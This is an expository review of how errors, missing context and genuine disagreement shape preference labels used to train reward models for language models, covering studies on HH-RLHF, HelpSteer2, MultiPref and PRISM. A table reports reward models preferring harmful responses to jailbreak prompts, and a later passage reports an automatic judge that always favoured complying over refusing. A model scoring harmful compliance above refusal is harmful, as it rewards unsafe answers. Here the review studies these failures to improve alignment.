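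### Confirmed errors in two data sets

The procedure differs for HelpSteer2, in which people rated single responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Song and colleagues took the 8,433 responses rated 4 and flagged 344 that made other top-rated responses less probable when used as examples. They then looked for responses rated below 2 that were similar to the flagged ones and answered similar prompts, which gave 70 pairs. Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 18 of them, compared with 4 of 70 control pairs drawn from unflagged records.

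One confirmed pair fits the definition of a contradiction well. Two users asked for research on road-reporting systems, and both responses cited studies that nobody could verify. One response was rated 4 and the other 1.

The confirmation rate was 4.5 times as high as in the controls, but with so few cases the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 13. The audit also misses most contradictions. Without the first filter, there would have been 2,610 pairs to check. If 4 in 70 of the 2,540 unflagged pairs are contradictions, the audit missed about 145, and the 18 it confirmed are about 11% of all contradictions.

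On HH-RLHF, Gemini judged 32.4% of flagged records to be mislabeled, 2.2 times the 14.9% rate for records chosen at random. That 14.9% rate implies roughly 24,000 wrong labels among all 160,800 records. The audit found 2,750 among the flagged records, so recall is again about 11%. The 8,500 verdicts took 14 minutes. At that speed, judging every record would take about four and a half hours, which may be worthwhile if the labels concern safety.

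The two data sets also needed different signals. A record's effect on its neighbours was useful for HelpSteer2, but on HH-RLHF it found no more errors than random selection. An engineer with a new data set would have to test both signals.

Ordinary training loss ranked the confirmed contradictions slightly better than the audit did. After about half a pass of DPO training, the loss had an AUC of 0.706, compared with 0.657 for the audit's score. The two methods used similar amounts of compute. However, an engineer can use the audit before training.

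### A language model as the judge

Gemini confirmed these errors without any human check, so "wrong" here means wrong according to Gemini's interpretation of its instructions. When Song and colleagues gave it 45 HelpSteer2 pairs a second time, it reached the same verdict on 36.

They also audited the HH-RLHF test set with two more arbitrating models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. The three models confirmed contradictions in 38%, 35% and 25% of pairs. Any two agreed on 60% to 68% of the pairs, and all three agreed on 48%. If their verdicts were unrelated but had the same confirmation rates, two models would agree on 53% to 57% of the pairs and all three on 33%, so the agreement is only modestly better than chance. Gemini by itself found 191 wrong test labels, but all three models confirmed only 38 of those.

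Other language models usually agreed with the arbitrators. Three models rejected the human label on 73% to 83% of Gemini's confirmed errors, compared with about 37% of the whole test set. Song and colleagues acknowledge that language models may share the same preferences, which weakens this support.

The model's preferences during training are better evidence that the labels conflict with the rest of the data. After most of a pass through the uncleaned data, the DPO model favoured the annotator's choice in only 41% of the confirmed contradictions, compared with 71% of a clean sample. But correct labels could produce the same result if they are rare.

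### Half a percentage point after repair

Song and colleagues then flipped 2,890 HH-RLHF training labels, deleted 974 pairs in which Gemini had judged both records' labels wrong, and trained a new model with DPO. Accuracy rose from 68.45% to 68.96% on the original test labels and from 69.18% to 69.77% on repaired test labels. Each figure comes from one training run. When they instead continued training from a shared checkpoint, with five random seeds per version of the training data, the gain on the repaired test labels was only 0.15 points.

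The gain was larger, at 3.6 points, on the 142 test labels that Gemini had flipped. However, Gemini also chose the training repairs, so this result mainly shows that the new model learned Gemini's judgements.

The Gemini arbitrator added little to overall accuracy. Deleting almost all the flagged pairs without using it gave 69.71% accuracy on the repaired test labels, 0.06 points lower than with arbitration. Small gains are unsurprising if roughly 24,000 labels are wrong and the repair changed or removed fewer than 4,000.

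To avoid deleting unusual prompts, the researchers exempt records that few other records have as a neighbour. This would protect a conversation on a rare topic, but a rare correct label on a common topic could still be deleted.

### Why noise estimates differ so much

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimate that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, compared with 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set about harmful content. Each figure is the share of examples flagged by Cleanlab, the software for confident learning. The two figures concern different kinds of judgment, though. In their setup, the PKU-SafeRLHF label places a single response in one of two classes by the severity of its harm, which is largely clear from the response's text.

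An HH-RLHF label marks which of two responses is better. The method scores one response at a time, and its 321,600 HH-RLHF examples are exactly twice the number of pairs. The classifier therefore probably had to predict whether a response was labeled better without seeing the other response.

That would make many correct labels look wrong, because the label also depends on the other response, which the classifier doesn't see. Suppose the quality of responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the better one always wins. A response of quality $q$ then beats a random competitor with probability $q$, and even the best possible classifier that sees only one response is wrong 25% of the time. Confident learning would set both thresholds at 2/3 and estimate that 17% of the labels are wrong, although every label is right.

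In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored both responses in each pair with an independent reward model. In four open data sets, the model's scores agreed with the recorded preference only 70% to 80% of the time.

| Data set | Estimate | What the researchers counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 39% | Cleanlab flags, probably on single responses | Pan and colleagues |
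| HH-RLHF | 15% | Random records whose label Gemini judged wrong | Song and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | 6% | Cleanlab flags on ratings of single responses | Pan and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | 20–30% | Pairs where a reward model preferred the rejected response | Djuhera and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.4% | Cleanlab flags on the severity of harm | Pan and colleagues |

Disagreement with a reward model does not prove that a label is wrong, because the reward model makes mistakes too. If labels are wrong with probability $e$ and the reward model with probability $m$, and the mistakes are independent, they disagree with probability

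$$e(1-m) + m(1-e)$$

If a reward model disagrees with 25% of the labels, the cause could be errors only in the labels, errors only in the reward model, or an error rate of about 15% in each. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some preferences were arbitrary or involved nearly identical responses. In such cases there may be no right answer. The reward model agreed with the labels more often on a set of programming answers, perhaps because faults in code are easier to see.

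### Training on noisy preferences

Developers can use a training method that tolerates wrong labels instead of finding each one. Xu and colleagues assume that annotators first form a true preference, which is then flipped with a probability that depends on the pair of responses. As with the braking records, the split in the recorded labels doesn't distinguish flips from true disagreement. Their method estimates the flip probability from features such as response length.

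With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way ranked 78.9% of test pairs correctly, compared with 65.0% for ordinary DPO. But the researchers generated the flips with the same type of formula that their method estimates, although they gave the method only some of the formula's inputs. Real annotators may not follow such a formula.

Pan and colleagues assume that similar responses deserve similar scores. Their method drops the examples that fit this pattern worst, using Cleanlab's estimate of the number of mislabeled examples to set how many to drop. When they flipped labels in PKU-SafeRLHF at a rate of 20%, this filtering raised the share of variance in the clean labels that the reward model explained from 64% to 77%. On HH-RLHF, the same rule would discard 39% of the data, based on an estimate that is probably far too high.

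*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later method by some of the same researchers, also uses a small set of trusted labels, equal to 5% of the training data, because noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to determine each example's error rate. On PKU-SafeRLHF with simulated errors, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 77% for the earlier method. The trusted labels in this test were original labels that the researchers had left unaltered. A developer would have to pay experts for trusted labels, which help only if the experts are right.

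Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used real disagreements between annotators. They assume that each comparison has one true answer, possibly a tie, and estimate both that answer and each annotator's reliability. They drop the pairs they estimate to be ties and give less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. On MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, this method raised a Llama-3-8B model's win rate on a set of difficult prompts from 43.7% to 46.6%, but a Qwen2.5-7B model's rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

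The method also raised the share of comparisons counted as ties from 12% to 29%. Some of those ties may reflect real differences in what annotators want. In the three-annotator cycle, each annotator is in the minority exactly once, so reliability scores give no reason to trust one over another. Treating all three comparisons as ties would remove the cycle from the training data, along with the evidence that the annotators wanted different things.

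## Are inconsistent preferences errors, missing context or real disagreement?

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B, and the other 40 prefer B. Some may have answered carelessly or at random. Some may have imagined a different user behind the prompt, so that each label is right for a user the record doesn't describe. Or they may all have understood the task in the same way and want different things from a language model. The recorded labels are identical in all three cases, but two follow-up questions would help to tell them apart:

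| Cause of the split | Same annotators answer again weeks later | Annotators learn the user's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | Many change their choice | They stay split |
| Missing context | Most repeat it, if they imagine the same user | They mostly agree |
| Real disagreement | Most repeat it | They stay split |

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that widely used preference data sets rarely contain repeated items. Researchers therefore usually have to infer the causes of inconsistent preferences from the responses themselves.

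### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, did this for MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. By that definition, annotators disagreed on 39% of about 10,000 MultiPref pairs and 24% of about 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, or 31% of the two sets together. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into four classes:

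| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
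| Refusal | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Error | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes. In one pair with several valid readings, a user asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described what the server could do, and the other printed a command prompt. In a disagreement over length, the responses to a question about gold and silver necklaces were 356 and 53 words long.

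Errors contributed to less than a quarter of the disagreements in each data set, but "error" here means a fault in a response, which some annotators might miss or consider minor. The list of causes has no category for annotators' own mistakes, such as misreading the task or pressing the wrong key. If an annotator made such a mistake on a pair with one long and one short response, the researchers would probably have attributed the disagreement to length. *Position* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites the study as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the disagreements, but the categories don't support so strong a claim. The study shows that most disagreements have a plausible cause other than a faulty response, though the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa of about 0.6).

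### One score for people who want different things

*Hidden context* is anything that shaped a preference label but is not given to the reward model. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term for the annotator's identity, their goal, and even random lapses of judgement. They studied what a reward model learns when it must give each response a single score without this context.

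Suppose the 60 annotators and the 40 annotators value the two responses like this:

| Group | Share | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 1 | 0 | A |
| Second | 40% | 0 | 10 | B |
| Average | | 0.6 | 4 | |

The Bradley–Terry model uses only A's 60% win rate. The best-fitting score difference is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ in favour of A, although B has the higher average value. This would not change if the second group valued B at 1,000, because a choice records which response someone prefers but not how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average values from such comparisons, however many there are.

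In one example, a chatbot advises students on applying to university. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it.

With more than two responses, the learned scores follow a voting rule called the *Borda count*. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other responses:

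$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal A} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the set of responses. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and the model can give each response any score.

This rule can reverse a majority preference. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so it averages 70% against the other two. The model therefore scores B above A, although most annotators prefer A to B. Without C, it would score A higher. The order of two responses can depend on which other responses the developer included.

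Hidden context doesn't always distort the learned ranking of responses. If it adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the ranking usually matches the order of the responses' average values, so annotator carelessness spread evenly across responses distorts the ranking less than a minority with a strong need does. Average value isn't always the right target, because it can favor whoever has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

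### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one data set

HH-RLHF mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels in about equal numbers. The goal behind each label is hidden context, because a reward model trained on the combined data isn't told which one applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how this affects jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful response. They measured how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one, and how often it picked the more helpful response to ordinary prompts:

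| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Picked the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A *distributional* reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. The cautious version ranks responses by the 1st percentile of that range. If the scores follow a bell curve, a harmful response with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 has a cautious score of $2 - 2.33 \times 1.5 \approx -1.5$. A refusal with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a cautious score of about 0.3, so it ranks higher.

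The improvement comes from scoring responses cautiously, because the distributional model did worse than the standard one when it used average scores. A developer who knows which goal each label served can train two models and decide openly how to combine them. The distributional model is more useful when nobody recorded those goals.

The width of the ranges can also reveal that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

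$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the average scores}}{\text{variance of the average scores} + \text{average variance within responses}}$$

which is 1 when hidden context has no effect. For one type of distributional model, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. Another type gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop is useful evidence, but a single value means little because it depends so much on the model. A low $r^2$ also doesn't distinguish a missing goal from random answers.

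Disputes between individual annotators are harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues trained distributional models on all the annotators' labels and tested whether the models could identify strongly disputed pairs. On MultiPref, the AUC was 0.615, compared with 0.458 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels. Both approaches predicted individual preferences correctly about 66% of the time, so modelling the disagreement did not reduce accuracy. However, an AUC of 0.615 is too low to justify removing pairs automatically.

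### Giving the reward model the missing context

If annotators disagree because they imagine different users, the user's purpose is a missing feature, like road surface in the braking records. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of giving this information to a reward model. They had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of responses, each with two contexts that lead to opposite preferences. For an essay on pineapple pizza, for example, a student in a nutrition class should prefer one response and a student in a business competition the other.

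| Added context | Source of the labels | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion for a good response | GPT-4 Turbo | 51.1% | 98.5% |
| User's situation and purpose | GPT-4 Turbo | 51.1% | 96.2% |
| User's profile | GPT-4 Turbo | 52.8% | 80.3% |
| Quality being judged, such as honesty (HHH) | Existing data set | 88.7% | 91.9% |
| Purpose guessed by GPT-4 (Chatbot Arena) | People | 77.2% | 78.1% |

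The first two gains are large by design, because every pair appears with both labels and a model without the context can't do better than chance. These gains show that a reward model can use missing context when it is supplied, but not how often missing context causes real disputes. On the existing data sets, the gains amount to about seven more correct choices out of roughly 220, and nine out of 1,000. Chatbot Arena doesn't record what users wanted, so a guessed purpose may also have been wrong.

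Pitis and colleagues show why a wrong guess matters. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in value between two responses in context $c$, $\hat\Delta_c$ the model's estimate in that context, and $\hat c$ the context the model assumes. Then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \le |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

Suppose a doctor would value a technical answer 2 points above a simple one. A model that knows the user is a doctor estimates a difference of 1.8 points, and one that assumes the user is a layperson estimates −1. The second model is off by 3 points, of which 2.8 come from its wrong assumption about the user. More preference labels of the same kind would mainly reduce the other 0.2.

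Context can also hint at the user's choice if it is written after that choice is known. When GPT-4 was shown which response the Chatbot Arena user had chosen before it described the user's purpose, accuracy rose to 90.9%. The system wouldn't have such a description for a new user.

Adding the correct context doesn't help if it has no effect on the model's scores. When Pitis and colleagues told models to rate bad responses higher, the reward model UltraRM's scores still matched the ordinary preference on 72% of Chatbot Arena pairs. A developer should therefore reverse the context on a few hundred pairs and check that the scores reverse too.

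### Predicting one annotator's choices

A user's past choices can replace a profile. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 infer five invented users' profiles from samples of their preferences. Average accuracy rose from 52.8% without a profile to 63.7% with two examples and 76.2% with 32, close to the 80.3% achieved with the true profiles. For two of the five users, accuracy without a profile was only 31% and 37%, so the model's default assumptions were contrary to what those users wanted. A later reward model in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) adapted well to users from the same synthetic data with five examples per user, and stopped improving at around 100.

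Real people are less predictable, but their choices still follow patterns. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 then predicted each person's ratings for 50 of the prompts. Its average error was about 25 points when given the group's average ratings of the other 100 prompts, and about 20 points when given the person's own ratings of them. Some of this improvement may only reflect how people use the scale, since someone who rates everything high is easy to predict even with no information about their values.

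Annotators' demographic and psychological traits were much less useful for predicting their ratings than their past ratings were. These traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits. Adding age or politics to a reward model's input would therefore recover little of the missing context.

A single reward model for everyone leaves many choices unexplained. In *PEBS* (2026), a model trained on the preferences of 1,113 people in PRISM, an international collection of rated conversations, correctly predicted 64% of the choices of 278 other people. A model with a fourteenth as many parameters was only about three percentage points worse, so a lack of capacity probably isn't the main limit. The remaining errors could come from differences between people, random answers or both. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly separates systematic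 variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't.

### Labels without a stable preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers have skipped a step. Before deciding how to combine preferences, they should check that the labels record preferences at all. The argument rests on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's finding in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. They divide labels into four types:

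| Type | What the annotator did | Example from PRISM | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answered without having a preference | Rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or reduce its weight |
| Constructed preference | Formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | Rated a neutral answer about Kanye West 87 and 54 | Ask a better question |
| Measurement artefact | Misread the task or the response | Rated a response that only repeated the user's words 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
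| Genuine preference | Expressed a real view, perhaps one still forming | Rated agreement with a political statement 63 and 85 | Train on it |

The four proposed consistency tests repeat the same item later, reword it, reverse the order of the responses, or compare answers to different items about the same value. None of them can detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "comforting", because both kinds of annotator would look perfectly consistent.

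The PRISM evidence comes from 44 cases in which someone rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as genuine. All 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk were non-attitudes, which they consider supporting evidence. This is partly circular, because they used the absence of any plausible preference about the content to identify non-attitudes. The annotator who gave "Hello" three different scores may also have been comparing the reply with different alternatives each time, which would be hidden context.

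It is also unclear how common such inconsistency is. The main analysis found a difference of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 closely matching PRISM pairs (20%). A robustness check with the same similarity threshold found differences that large in 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%). The larger set may include different responses to similar prompts, which can deserve different scores.

The rewording test used three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. About 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's control systems while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a similar request about suppressing its automatic shutdown. That inconsistency is serious if the ratings are used to train a safety filter. But the group as a whole also rated the first wording 15 points higher, so some raters may have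 seen a difference that the researchers did not.

### The 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In their detailed results, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt from PluriHarms and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they used only the more consistent half, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The published figure seems to be the sum of the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

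They also report that filtering shifts average ratings by 13.2 points, but that is the gap between the more and less consistent halves. Removing the less consistent half would shift the overall average by only about half as much.

A bigger problem is how inconsistency is measured. The measure compares the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, with the variance of randomly chosen ratings by the same person, and doesn't use repeated items. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 90 therefore counts as more consistent than someone who gives 90 to a request for instructions and 20 to a question about avoiding risks, although the second rater may be reading more carefully. The less consistent raters also judged prompts less harmful on average, so this filter would remove many permissive raters whether or not their views were stable.

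### Information in unstable choices

People often reply that unstable choices still carry information. If someone picks A over B 75% of the time, the best score difference is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, which describes a weak preference quite well. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. They object when no preference exists, or when the choice depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the responses.

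Random labels do little harm to a ranking, just as evenly spread label flips do little harm to the choice between classifiers. Safety decisions with a low threshold are more sensitive to random labels. If 30% of labels are coin tosses, a prompt that nobody considers harmful would get "harmful" labels 15% of the time, which could be enough to trigger a refusal. Labels that depend on wording or order are worse because they push the scores in one direction, and collecting more labels doesn't correct this.

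A filter that compares annotators with the majority removes people who consistently hold minority views. HelpSteer2's original release left out the samples with the most disagreement, which would have hidden such views. Comparing annotators with their own earlier answers is safer, because someone with a stable minority view passes the filter.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. In their example, 500 repeated labels would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats are enough to catch someone who answers two-way choices at random, who would match 16 or more earlier answers only 0.6% of the time. They are too few to rank the other annotators, because someone who repeats 80% of choices on average could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95%. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering annotators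 this way produces better reward models.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Evidence that favours it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel | Annotators reverse their own label on a second look, or a response contains a fault that someone can verify | Turning a minority view into the majority's |
| Clarify the instructions | Annotators repeat their choices but explain the criterion differently, or disputes cluster on one kind of request | Settling a question of values without saying so |
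| Add context | Annotators agree once they know the user's purpose, and the system will know it too | Guessing the purpose wrongly |
| Model a distribution | Annotators still disagree with full context, or nobody recorded the context | Treating random answers as diversity |
| Keep several reward models | Labels follow known goals or groups, each with enough examples | Leaving open which model decides |

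Relabelling is the least supported general remedy, because changing the 40 minority labels in the opening example wouldn't change what those 40 people want. It suits disputes that involve false statements, once someone has checked the facts.

Clearer instructions look most promising for refusals. In MultiPref, 20% of the disputes involved two different refusals, and a written policy could settle many of those. Without one, automatic evaluation may set the policy by accident. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model acts as judge. In 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance.

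The easiest way to add missing context is often to ask the user, but automatic judges can mark responses down for asking. On ambiguous prompts, a language-model judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to responses that asked what the user meant. A developer who relies on such a judge would train the model to guess. Part of the evidence for asking comes from HealthBench, where physicians disagreed more when context was missing.

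Predicting a distribution and training separate reward models both require each annotator's label, not just the majority vote. Xu and colleagues urge developers to publish those labels and to collect ratings as well as comparisons. Ratings would help with the example in which one group values B at 10, because comparisons don't show how strong a preference is. They wouldn't solve it completely, since one person's 10 may mean the same as another's 6. Chew and colleagues suggest choosing between combining labels, personalising the model and predicting a distribution by measuring how much of the variation comes from individual annotators, but they tested this on sentence pairs, not preferences.

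Separate models work best for preferences that can differ between users, such as length or format, and are a poor way to handle requests that could injure other people. The rater who gave one of the reactor requests a harm score of 0 may have meant it, but a model personalised to that rater would still put everyone near the reactor at risk.
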